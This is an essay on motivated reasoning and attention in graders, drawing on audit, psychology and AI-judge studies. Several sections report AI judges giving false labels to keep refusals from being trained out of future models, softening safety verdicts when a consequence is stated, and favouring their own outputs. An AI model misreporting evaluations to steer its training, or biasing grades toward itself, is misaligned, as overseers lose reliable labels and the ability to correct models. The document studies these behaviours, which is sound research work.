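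An expert who scores an offender's lack of remorse from a long file is doing much the same work as a grader who scores a model's honesty from a transcript. Their roles are less alike, because a crowd worker comparing two anonymous responses has no client. An employee grading their own company's model, or a consultant hoping for another contract, is closer to the experts' position.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

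In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly selected about half of 473 plants, assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of these auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

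Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system reported 7% of plants as over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and still showed the plant as compliant.

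Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's audits under the two systems, so it did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, higher fees, repeat readings or accuracy pay. They found some non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay contributed.

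Outside evaluators hired by a developer are in a similar position to the auditors under the old arrangement. The developer chooses them, pays them and can replace them, which gives them a reason to be lenient. But a pollution reading leaves less to interpretation than a score for honesty, and many of the auditors probably weren't judging anything. Audits often cost less than taking the readings would have, which suggests that some auditors invented the numbers. The experiment is therefore better evidence about false reporting than about distorted judgment.

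### Telling an AI judge what is at stake

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges label 1,520 fixed responses as safe or unsafe. The responses ranged from sound answers and refusals to subtly flawed and openly harmful ones. Each judge graded every response once with no stated consequence and once under each of three prompts, giving 18,240 judgments in total. One prompt said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that such models would be permanently removed from use, and the third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

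The table shows the share of 150 subtly harmful or misleading responses that each judge flagged as unsafe. The responses answered prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests.

| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Removal | Wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

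Every warning or promise reduced detection. The promise of wide deployment reduced it most, by 9.8 points. The threat of retraining reduced it by up to 7.1 points, and the threat of removal by up to 5.3.

The judges usually flagged fewer of the sound HarmBench answers too. With the retraining sentence, Qwen's flags on them fell from 10.0% to 7.3%. Combined with its figures in the table, these rates give an unchanged d' of 1.0 and a c that rises from 0.78 to 0.95, so Qwen separated flawed answers from sound ones equally well but required more evidence to flag an answer. DeepSeek-R1's 9.8-point drop looks worse, because its flags on sound answers barely fell and its d' dropped from about 0.9 to 0.7.

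The effect was much less consistent on WildGuard, a second set of safety prompts. Across both sets, flagging fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16, 13 of them on WildGuard. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points for the two sets together, but their detailed results show average drops of only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The experiment also lacked a control sentence. The ordinary prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant, so adding any passage that began "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" might have changed the verdicts, whatever its content.

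### Can an AI judge have a motive?

At least three things could explain a judge's leniency. The judge may have a goal, in the limited sense that its verdicts steer toward some outcome. It may imitate people, who often soften an assessment when someone's job depends on it. Or training may have linked phrases such as "critical safety audit" to milder verdicts, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means.

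If the judges in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues were trying to protect the model they graded, they should have been lenient under all three prompts, because a high score always helped that model. The researchers had expected the promise of wide deployment to make judges stricter, and they call the opposite result a paradox. It would be one if the judges were trying to protect users rather than the model. But judges protecting the model should have been most lenient when it faced permanent removal, and that threat had no larger effect than the threat of retraining. The explanation that judges imitate people has the same problem, because people generally consider dismissal worse than retraining.

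The similar effects of threats and promises are easier to explain as a response to wording. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences taught the models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, but they didn't compare models with and without such training. General leniency doesn't fit all their results either. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions, the two larger judges flagged fewer flawed answers under all three prompts but flagged more of the needless refusals.

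The most informative test reverses the consequence of a verdict and keeps everything else the same. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an Anthropic report, using transcripts in which a Claude model refused an operator's request on ethical grounds. Claude judges were asked only whether the model had followed the operator's instructions, which it plainly had not. When told that a truthful label would help train such refusals out of future models, the judges often gave a false one. When they were told instead that a false label would have this effect, most of these errors disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%.

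Wording alone is a poor explanation for that reversal, because both prompts mentioned training and penalties and differed mainly in which label would cause the damage. Some judges also gave the false label when they were free to decline, and in some of their written reasoning they acknowledged the refusal and then chose the label for its effect on training. The judges might instead be imitating a principled employee who falsifies a form, which is harder to rule out. But if a model does this reliably, its verdicts depend on the consequences just as they would if it had the goal itself, and the developer gets the same false labels.

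AI judges can therefore have a directional motive in the functional sense. Lynch and colleagues showed this in a narrow set of cases they had searched for, in which the judges graded refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important. Judges from other developers made far fewer such errors, but the researchers hadn't looked as hard for cases those models might care about. The smaller, less regular shifts that Gupta and colleagues found could arise without a goal.

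### Judges that prefer their own answers

AI judges often favor their own outputs, even when the prompt mentions no consequences. A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so the preference alone doesn't show self-interest. To account for this, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did.

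*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 3,800 sets of answers. Four of five models rated their own answers more favorably than judges from other model families (groups of related models, usually from one developer) did. Five of six comparisons between members of the same family also showed favoritism, which authorship can't explain because the judge hadn't written the answer.

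Familiarity could explain both preferences. A model can easily predict text like its own, and judges may give predictable text higher scores. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts more easily. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On a scale where 1 means no self-preference, these outputs scored 1.48 for programming tasks and 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity therefore leaves a good deal of self-preference unexplained for programming, but almost none for health.

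Self-preference was stronger for outputs that the judge recognized as its own, reaching 1.88 for programming. But outputs a judge recognizes are probably also typical of that judge, so recognition is hard to separate from familiarity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) investigates response style and the data used in the later stages of training as other possible causes.

A false label separates the two more cleanly, because it changes the apparent author and leaves the text equally familiar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels changed judges' scores for identical outputs. In one comparison, the judges' own outputs averaged 5.16 when correctly labeled "self" and 4.60 when falsely labeled "other". An earlier experiment in the same paper removed stylistic clues by having models select items instead of writing text. Judges then showed no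 significant preference for their own selections, after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and each judge's strictness.

Other tests of labels had different results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, revealing which model wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. The tiny shift in Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos 5.1 suggests that a "self" label can have very little effect.

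Even a large effect would not prove that the judge had a motive. The judge might expect its own work to be good, as some graders expect of work with a human author's name on it. Or it might lack the knowledge to spot its own errors. A model that has learned the wrong dose for a drug will write that dose in its answer and later, as a judge, mark it correct. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research showing that simple comparisons can fail to separate bias from real differences in quality, and that judges also favor models that behave like them.

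To test for a motive, an experimenter could attribute the same answer either to the judge or to another model, and tell the judge in half of the runs that the developer will retire whichever model scores lower. If the judge's preference for answers labeled as its own grew under this threat, self-interest would be a better explanation than familiarity, because the threat doesn't change how familiar the answer is. Without such a test, self-preference is good evidence that the judge is biased, but only weak evidence that it has a motive.

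### Paying for correct verdicts

Graders might judge more accurately if their stake were in reaching the correct verdict rather than a particular one. *Bias in the loop* tested this with 2,784 people who checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. On a typical screen, participants read that a company's emissions in a certain category were 533 tonnes in 2020 and were asked whether this was correct. The researchers had written the supposed AI answers themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

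Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. It may have been too small, since an average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence on top of a fee of £1.95. Participants may also have thought the top 10% was out of reach, or already been trying their best.

The effort of correcting errors made more difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than those who only had to reject it. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was similar (68%, compared with 66% for the others). There was no difference in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work discouraged rejection, much as the written explanation discouraged a fail in the earlier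 $5 example. In a batch where nearly every suggestion was wrong, the same reluctance would have lowered accuracy.

Larger incentives can have side effects. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They made a first judgment, saw an AI's advice, and then made a final judgment. They earned $0.50 for a correct answer, and in one condition they also lost $0.80 for a wrong one. Unaided people get about 55% of these reviews right, so under that rule someone working alone would lose 8.5 cents per review on average.

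The penalty didn't make people reliably better at using the advice. It reduced the rate at which they kept a correct first judgment after wrong advice by 6% when the advice came without an explanation, and by 8% when it came with one written by ChatGPT. Under a 30-second limit, participants answered faster and slightly less accurately. Every condition included the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether paying for correct answers is better than a flat fee. But it suggests that people who can't judge the evidence may respond to higher stakes by relying on someone else's answer.

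### Answering to someone else

A firm can also create an accuracy motive by making graders explain their verdicts. Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) concludes that accountability best encourages self-critical thinking when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care about accuracy, and more about how people reached their judgment than about the particular result. It should also be reasonably well informed and have a legitimate reason to ask.

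People tend to move toward an opinion they know their audience holds. A grader who must explain a fail to a manager eager to launch has a directional motive, even if the firm calls the meeting a quality review. The experts in the study by Murrie and colleagues also knew which side their client was on. A grader who reports to an auditor with no known preference has less reason to favor a particular verdict.

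Kunda cites experiments by Tetlock in which people showed less bias if they were told before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify their judgments. Telling them after they had seen the evidence, but before they gave their judgments, had no effect. The timing matters because a grader who has formed an impression can't go back and read more carefully unless the output is still there to check. A firm that plans to audit its graders should therefore tell them before they open the first brief.

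Accountability can also make judgments worse. In another experiment that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person thought harder, but they also gave more weight to irrelevant information. A grader who must defend a score of 7 might mark briefs down for their headings because headings are easy to write about.

The Gujarat auditors were accountable for a result, matching a second reading, and their reports still improved. Pollution could be measured in a standard way, and the main problem was that auditors weren't reporting what the measurement would have shown. The same rule would be riskier for deciding whether a brief's outlook is "balanced". If the only reference is one checker's opinion, graders who earn more by matching it have a reason to learn the checker's tastes.

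### When ability is the limit

A bonus can't make graders apply a rule they don't understand. In the emissions experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with altered digits and about 77% of those that took a real figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the definitions of emissions. Accuracy was 21% on one further table, where the suggestion was correct but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

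Random guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so participants were applying a plausible but mistaken rule on the hardest tables rather than just guessing. More effort might only have made them apply it more consistently.

Kunda argues that an accuracy motive reduces a bias only when people have a better method available, know that it is better, and can use it when they choose. A grader who skipped the division in the brief has such a method, and expecting an audit may be enough to make them do the calculation. But a grader who doesn't know that the company changed its definition of revenue last year could recheck the division repeatedly and still pass a misleading growth rate.

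A firm can find out which problem it has by giving a few graders plenty of time and a generous reward on briefs with known errors. If they catch the arithmetic mistakes but still miss the accounting ones, the firm should pay for training or hire an accountant. The same applies to an AI judge without access to the company's filing, since telling it that the verdict is important won't supply the missing figures.

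## Whether motivation changes what graders see or only what they report

A grader who stands to gain from a pass might read the brief's outlook for next year and sincerely find it balanced. Another might notice that it is one-sided and pass it anyway. The verdicts look the same, and psychologists have argued since the 1940s about which of the two happens when people judge what is in front of them. They call the idea that wanting something changes how it looks "motivated perception". The usual argument for it runs as follows:

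1. Rewards change what people report seeing.
2. People's reports reveal what they see.
3. Therefore, rewards change what people see.

Both sides accept that rewards change reports. They disagree about whether the reports reflect what people see, because a report can also reflect a guess, a strategy for earning money or a wish to please the experimenter.

### Orange juice and an ambiguous animal

In *See What You Want to See*, Balcetis and Dunning (2006) told students that a computer would decide whether they had to drink fresh orange juice or a lumpy, foul-smelling vegetable smoothie. For some students, a letter on the screen meant juice and a number meant the smoothie. For others, it was the reverse. The screen then showed a figure that could be read as either a B or a 13 for 0.4 seconds. Of the students who hoped for a letter, 72% reported a B and none reported a 13. Of those who hoped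 for a number, 61% reported a 13 and 24% reported a B. The rest said nothing had appeared.

A second experiment used a drawing that looks like either a horse's head or a seal. Students won or lost points depending on which animals appeared, and a negative final score meant eating partly liquefied canned beans. By the last round, some students needed a horse to escape the beans and others needed a seal. 67% of those who needed a horse reported one, and 73% of those who needed a seal reported one. Other students played the same game with nothing to eat at the end, and about two-thirds of them reported a horse whichever animal was worth more. The sequence of animals had given both sets of students the same expectations, so expectation doesn't explain the difference.

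The students might have lied to get the juice. To check, Balcetis and Dunning showed 28 students a clear B or a clear 13, and all of them reported it truthfully, even when that meant drinking the smoothie. But someone who wouldn't call a clear B a 13 might still report whichever answer got them the juice if they weren't sure what had flashed past.

A better test changed the reward after the drawing had disappeared. Twenty-seven students saw the horse-seal drawing while hoping for one kind of animal, and the experimenter then said there had been a mistake and the other kind meant juice. Students who simply reported whichever animal earned them juice should have followed the new rule. But all 13 who had first hoped for a farm animal reported a horse, which now meant the smoothie. Of the 14 who had first hoped for a sea creature, 4 reported a seal, 8 a horse and 2 nothing. The only evidence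 for an effect of hope is that four students in the second group reported a seal and none in the first group did, but those four reports are hard to explain as lies because a seal now meant the smoothie.

Two indirect measures are less convincing. A hidden camera filmed where students first looked when the labels "farm animal" and "sea creature" appeared after the drawing. Of those hoping for a sea creature, 42% looked first at the "sea creature" label, compared with 14% of those hoping for a farm animal. But students may have looked first at the label they wanted to choose, whatever they had seen in the drawing.

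In the other test, students who had just seen the drawing were quicker to recognize words related to the animal they wanted, such as "flipper" for those who wanted a seal. Balcetis and Dunning took this as a sign of what the students had seen. Yet the students who wanted a sea creature were faster with sea words on average even though 76% of them reported a horse. Students also showed a weaker version of the effect before they saw the drawing, so the word test may have measured what they were hoping for.

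### When a wishful answer earns nothing

Students could avoid the beans by reporting the right animal, whatever they had seen. Later experiments removed this incentive by basing people's pay on what was really there rather than on what they reported.

In one study, thirty people in a brain scanner viewed blends of a face and a scene and earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on "face" or "scene", and the participant shared the win or loss. The outcome of the bet depended on the picture and not on the participant's answer, so a wishful answer could lose money but never gain any. Participants still leaned toward the answer they wanted to be true. When an opponent placed the bet, they leaned the other way, so reading the word "face" doesn't by itself explain the effect. Activity in visual areas of the brain also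 shifted toward the wanted category, especially in people whose answers were most biased. The review *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing* argues that motivation biases both perception and action, through distinct neural systems.

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, used a similar payment rule in a game about factories. Eighty-four people watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and had to decide whether the factory made mostly telephones or mostly televisions. Each person had "invested" in one kind of factory, and gained points if they were in that kind and lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered. A correct answer earned a separate reward, and people could watch for as long as they liked.

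In an experiment by Gesiarz and colleagues, participants mistook 31% of the factories they didn't want for the kind they did, and made the opposite mistake with 25% of the factories they wanted. They also watched fewer items before reaching the conclusion they wanted. When the researchers fitted drift diffusion models, both the starting point and the drift rate were biased toward that conclusion. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same results.

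However, the telephones and televisions in this game were easy to tell apart, and the bias lay in what people concluded from the series. The game is good evidence that wanting a conclusion changes how people weigh evidence, but we can learn little from it about whether wanting something changes how it looks.

### Other reasons for a biased report

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of desires, emotions, beliefs and similar states on what people see. They argued that none was compelling evidence, because more ordinary causes could produce the same reports from participants.

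A change in judgment can look like a change in perception. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. Other researchers repeated the experiment with more precise questions. They found the effect when they asked people how far away the target felt, taking nonvisual factors into account, but not when they asked how far away it looked.

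People may also give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Volunteers who wore a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper, but not if the experimenters had told them it held monitoring equipment. Strategy can also look like a change in perception. In a contest to land a beanbag closest to a gift card, people threw short when the card was worth $25 but not when it was worth nothing, as if the valuable card looked closer. In a later experiment, people who were asked to hit the card directly threw farther.

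Firestone and Scholl also tested an earlier finding that people rated a room as darker after thinking about unethical acts. They replaced the numbers on the rating scale with gray patches. If these thoughts made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should cancel out. People still chose darker patches, so the effect was probably not visual.

Most of these examples concern effort or mood, and they don't refute the experiments with ambiguous figures. Firestone and Scholl suggest that attention could explain those results. People can reverse a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can appear to face either of two ways, by attending to a different corner. Balcetis and Dunning didn't measure attention to the figure, so their students may have concentrated on whichever part looked most like the animal they wanted to see. Firestone and Scholl compare this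 to closing one's eyes, which changes what reaches the visual system but not how the system processes it.

### Digits, moving dots and gaze

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tested that explanation by tracking people's eyes. In their first experiment, 60 people looked across a screen toward a gray disc. As their eyes moved, the disc split into two, one above the other. For 0.3 seconds, each disc showed visual noise that might contain a digit. Participants then said whether a particular disc had contained a digit. They earned points equal to the digit for a correct "yes" and 5 points for a correct "no", and lost 5 points for a mistake. They knew that one position mostly held digits above 5 and the other mostly digits below 5.

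In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, people's sensitivity to digits (d') was 0.63 at the high-value position and 0.45 at the low-value one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. On average, people's eyes landed slightly closer to the high-value position. Those whose eyes landed closer to it detected digits better there and worse at the other position. After Wolf and colleagues adjusted for where people looked, the difference in sensitivity disappeared. This fits the idea that motivation changes where people look, but the original difference was small and uncertain, and the researchers didn't control where people looked. People were also more inclined to report a digit at the high-value position, which could reflect either perception or reporting.

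The second experiment was designed to separate what people see from what they report. When people follow a moving object, their eyes usually move at the speed the object appears to move. Twenty people followed two dots, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. At first, with no special reward, their eye speeds agreed closely with their answers (a correlation of 0.95). Then half earned 10 cents for correctly choosing the first dot and 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, while the other half had the reverse.

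If the better-paid dot had looked faster, people's eyes should have followed it faster. On a scale where zero means no bias, their answers shifted by 1.75 toward the better-paid dot, but their eye movements shifted by only 0.04. The reward changed people's answers, but there was no sign that it changed what they saw. With 20 people, though, the 95% interval for the eye-movement shift runs from about −0.9 to 1.0, so a perceptual bias half as large as the bias in the answers remains possible.

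Wolf and colleagues then tested ambiguous images, including the B/13 figure, the horse-seal drawing and blends of a face and a house. Sixteen people pressed a button whenever their perception flipped. Their gaze usually shifted first, about 0.3 seconds earlier for the horse-seal drawing and the face-house blends. When the researchers asked them to see one version on purpose, without mentioning eye movements, they looked at different parts of the image depending on the version.

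To test whether gaze causes the change, the researchers had 24 people keep their eyes on a chosen spot while an image appeared for 0.3 seconds. The spot influenced what people reported for three of the four drawings. For the fourth, the horse-seal drawing, the effect went in the expected direction but could have been chance. The spot also affected the face-house blends. The face and house seemed equally strong at 43% face when people looked between the eyes, and at 49% when they looked at part of the house.

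Nobody in these last two experiments was rewarded for seeing a particular version, so the experiments show that gaze can bias perception, but not that it did so for the students hoping for orange juice. Gaze is an especially doubtful explanation for the original B/13 result, because that figure was an inch wide and disappeared after 0.4 seconds, which left little room or time to look at different parts.

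### Judging a line and reproducing it

In *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023) found another way to separate a decision from the experience behind it. They showed 138 people lines for half a second each. Participants learned only after each line disappeared whether they had to say if it was longer or shorter than a reference line, or to reproduce its length, so they had no reason to look differently for the two tasks.

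The researchers tried to bias people in three ways. One group saw lines with arrowheads at the ends, an illusion that makes lines look longer or shorter. Another group saw more lines of one kind than the other, and a third was penalized more for one kind of mistake. The table shows how strongly each method shifted decisions and reproductions, in Cohen's d.

| Source of bias | Effect on decisions | Effect on reproductions |
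|---|---|---|
| Arrowheads | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| More lines of one kind | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Unequal penalties | 1.08 | −0.12 |

The penalties changed decisions the most, yet people reproduced the lines at almost the same length whichever mistake carried the larger penalty. The illusion changed both decisions and reproductions, which shows that the reproduction task can detect a change in how a line looks.

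In further experiments, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues fitted drift diffusion models to similar decisions. Unequal penalties affected the drift as well as the starting point, even though they had not changed reproductions. A biased drift therefore doesn't prove that perception is biased, which weakens the modeling evidence from the scanner experiment and the factory game. The brain activity is stronger evidence. But the face-and-scene pictures stayed on screen for four seconds, long enough for participants to look around, and Wolf and colleagues note that both gaze and responses can alter activity in the relevant areas.

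The evidence against motivated perception also has a weakness, because the dot and line experiments rewarded particular answers. Suppose someone in the dot experiment is 80% sure that the second dot was faster, but "first" is the better-paid answer. Saying "second" earns 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 cents on average, and saying "first" earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents. Wolf and colleagues point out that accurate answers would have earned the most, but nobody could be sure of the answer when the speeds were nearly equal, so biased answers were a sensible way to make money.

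In the scanner experiment and the factory game, people earned nothing extra for a biased answer, so their bias must have had another source. The dot and line experiments show that paying people for an answer can change what they report without detectably changing what they see. They don't show whether the same is true when people want something to be true. The difference matters for grading because a consultant paid for each pass has a reason to say the model is good, while an engineer who built it may simply want it to be good.

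### Different remedies for looking and reporting

Both sides agree that motives can change where people look and what they report. They disagree about whether a motive can change how the same image appears to someone who looks at it in the same way. A firm can improve its grading without settling this, but it needs to know whether its graders are failing to look or misreporting what they found.

Suppose the firm pays graders a bonus for every brief that passes, and one grader skims the sentence with the 12% figure. The firm can require graders to calculate the growth rate themselves and write it down before giving a verdict. This directs their attention to the error even if the bonus stays in place.

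The same rule does little to stop a grader who already knows that 12% is wrong and passes the brief for the money. More checking also wouldn't have helped the AI judge that counted all 200 customer records and then deferred to the expert. To change the first grader's verdict, the firm has to stop paying for passes. Ending the bonus may also make graders look more carefully, if the bonus was why they skimmed. But the firm can't remove every motive. An engineer who hopes their own model will launch will still hope so without a bonus, so the firm can only direct the engineer's attention or give the brief to someone else.

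A grader may read the whole outlook and sincerely weigh it too generously, as the factory players seem to have done. Requiring a calculation or ending a bonus may not help in that case, because the grader has already read the relevant information and is reporting an honest opinion.

### From brief images to long texts

Like the perception experiments described earlier, most of these studies used images shown briefly rather than long reviews. The stakes were also low, usually a few cents or an unpleasant drink, whereas a contract may depend on a grader's verdict. And unlike an ambiguous drawing, the growth rate in the brief is printed clearly, so it is unlikely to look like 15% to anyone, however much they want the brief to pass.

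To decide whether the company's outlook is balanced, a grader has to remember earlier paragraphs and infer what the company left out. In Kunda's theory, motives affect this step by making the grader's search of memory one-sided. An experiment on how fast a dot seems to move can't test that. Even if motives never change perception, a biased grader may still believe the wrong verdict.

For a long text, it is therefore more useful to ask whether graders believe what they report. The line experiment suggests a test. Graders with and without a stake in a pass could read the brief without knowing their next task. Some in each group would then give a verdict, and the others would list the risks that the outlook mentions, with no reward attached to the list. If the stake changed verdicts but not lists, it would probably be affecting what graders report or how they weigh what they read. If graders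 with a stake also listed fewer risks, the stake would probably have affected their reading or memory.

### The same distinction in an AI judge

What would count as seeing, as opposed to reporting, is an open question for an AI judge, which has no gaze to track and may have no experience for its report to match. But an experimenter can still ask whether a stake changes the information the judge extracts from an output or only the verdict it gives. The false labels that Lynch and colleagues found look like misreporting, because some judges acknowledged the refusal in their reasoning. The small shifts toward leniency that Gupta and colleagues found could be misreporting or a change in what the judges extracted.

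Experimenters can run a test on language models that is impossible with people, by changing the order of the prompt. Most language models process text from left to right, so later text can't change how the model encoded earlier text. If the experimenter puts the stake after the brief, the model encodes the brief as it would without the stake. Any effect on the verdict must come from how the model uses that encoding or from what it reports. This is a stricter version of switching the reward after students had seen the horse-seal drawing. If the stake matters only when it comes first, it may have changed the encoding, though the position of a sentence can also matter for other reasons, as it did with the experts' notes.

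Separating use from reporting is harder. Asking the judge for the growth rate instead of a verdict, as in the line experiment, would not be enough, because the stake would still be in the prompt. A judge that answers "12%" might have failed to do the division or might be giving the figure that supports a pass. The experimenter could instead look inside the model for a signal that distinguishes correct growth rates from incorrect ones, then check whether that signal stays the same when the stake changes the verdict. The experimenter would also need to alter the signal directly and see whether the verdict changes, because a model can contain information that it never uses in its answer.

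## Attention: what graders leave unchecked

A grader who never divides 46 by 40 can't misjudge the result or keep quiet about it. The error happens earlier, when the grader decides where to look and when to stop. A motive can affect that decision, as the gaze experiments suggested, and so can an expectation. A grader who believes that a model rarely makes mistakes has less reason to look for them. This is often a good way to save time, so checking less isn't necessarily careless.

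### How much checking is worth doing

The right amount of checking depends on how likely an error is and how much it would cost to miss. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns this into a formula. (The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat.)

Suppose an output contains an error with probability q, and a grader who looks for the error needs κ minutes on average to find it. If each extra minute of looking is as likely to succeed as the last, the chance of still having missed the error after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). An error that the grader finds costs R minutes to repair. One that the grader misses costs c minutes later, often of somebody else's time. (This c is a cost in minutes and has nothing to do with the criterion c.)

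The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly q/κ, and saves c − R minutes if it does. It is worth spending only if q is above

q† = κ / (c − R)

Above that threshold, the grader should continue until another minute of checking would save less than a minute on average. The best checking time is

V* = κ ln(q/q†)

where q is the error rate the grader believes, since the grader doesn't know the true one. Lijo took the mathematics from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked on for the US Navy in the 1940s.

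Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to undo if the grader misses it. Then q† is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. The table applies the formula to three graders who check the same model's work. The true error rate is 10%, but only the second grader knows this.

| Believed error rate | Checking time | Outputs with a missed error | Total cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
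| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5% | 51.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 0.17% | 22.4 minutes |

The trusting grader finishes more than 11 minutes sooner than the well-informed one, but misses ten times as many errors and loses the firm 33.5 more minutes per output. The suspicious grader wastes only about 4 minutes. Too much trust usually wastes more time than too much suspicion, because the time spent on extra checking grows slowly while the time lost to missed errors multiplies.

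The formula also shows when it is sensible to check less. If the model's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a well-informed grader should cut checking from 12.3 minutes to 8.9. Missed errors stay at 0.85% of outputs, so in this range a better model saves the grader time without reducing the errors that get through. Below an error rate of 0.85%, the grader should stop checking.

A firm needs a lot of evidence before it can stop checking a model's outputs. The colleague who praised the model's last fifty briefs had real evidence if someone had checked all fifty properly. But fifty correct briefs in a row show only that the error rate is below 5.8%, at 95% confidence. A grader who took 5.8% as the error rate should still check for nearly ten minutes. By Lijo's calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.85% would take 352 correct outputs in a row.

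Even a grader with accurate beliefs may check too little if someone else bears the consequences of missed errors. Suppose the firm loses 600 minutes to a missed error, but the grader loses only 60, to an awkward meeting and some rework. The grader's own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%, so with a true error rate of 10% the grader has no reason to check. People in the emissions experiment had to supply a correction for every figure they rejected, and that effort discouraged them in a similar way.

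Lijo's model greatly simplifies checking by assuming that an output has at most one important error and that the grader never flags a correct passage. It also assumes that a search can always continue, whereas a one-page brief has only so many figures to check. If the chance of finding an error changes during the search, the logarithmic formula no longer holds. But Lijo proves that, however that chance changes, underestimating the error rate never lengthens the best checking time and so never reduces the number of missed errors.

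### An AI reviewer told the wrong error rate

Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief it checked had nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for each of three companies. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had drafted the briefs from company filings that appeared after the models' training data ended. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's filing at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. According to its prompt, each lookup took 3 minutes and a missed error would waste 10 hours.

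In the main comparison, the reviewer checked the same 40 drafts under different prompts. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in 30% of them, such as a number from the wrong quarter or one with two digits swapped. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every planted error. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made 7.2 fewer lookups on average and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. Nine of the twelve planted errors remained, leaving a wrong figure in 22.5% of the final briefs. Based on the times given in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

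The reviewer was wrong to believe the error rate was 3%, but skipping the full check was reasonable given that belief. A full check took 27 minutes and a missed error would lose 600, so checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%. At 3%, skipping the check would have lost an average of 18 minutes.

Under Lijo's formula, checking should increase gradually with the believed error rate, but the reviewer mostly checked everything or nothing. When Lijo gave it true rates ranging from 2% upward, it made either nine lookups or none in 96% of reviews. It checked nothing in three quarters of reviews at 2%, every line in about half of them at 5%, and every line in all of them from 10% up. A false rate might therefore do little harm if it stays above the break-even point. For example, telling this reviewer 10% when the true rate was 30% would probably not have changed how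 much it checked.

A partial check would have been useful. In a separate test with a fixed number of lookups, the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. It did better than chance with a single lookup because it tended to pick a suspicious line.

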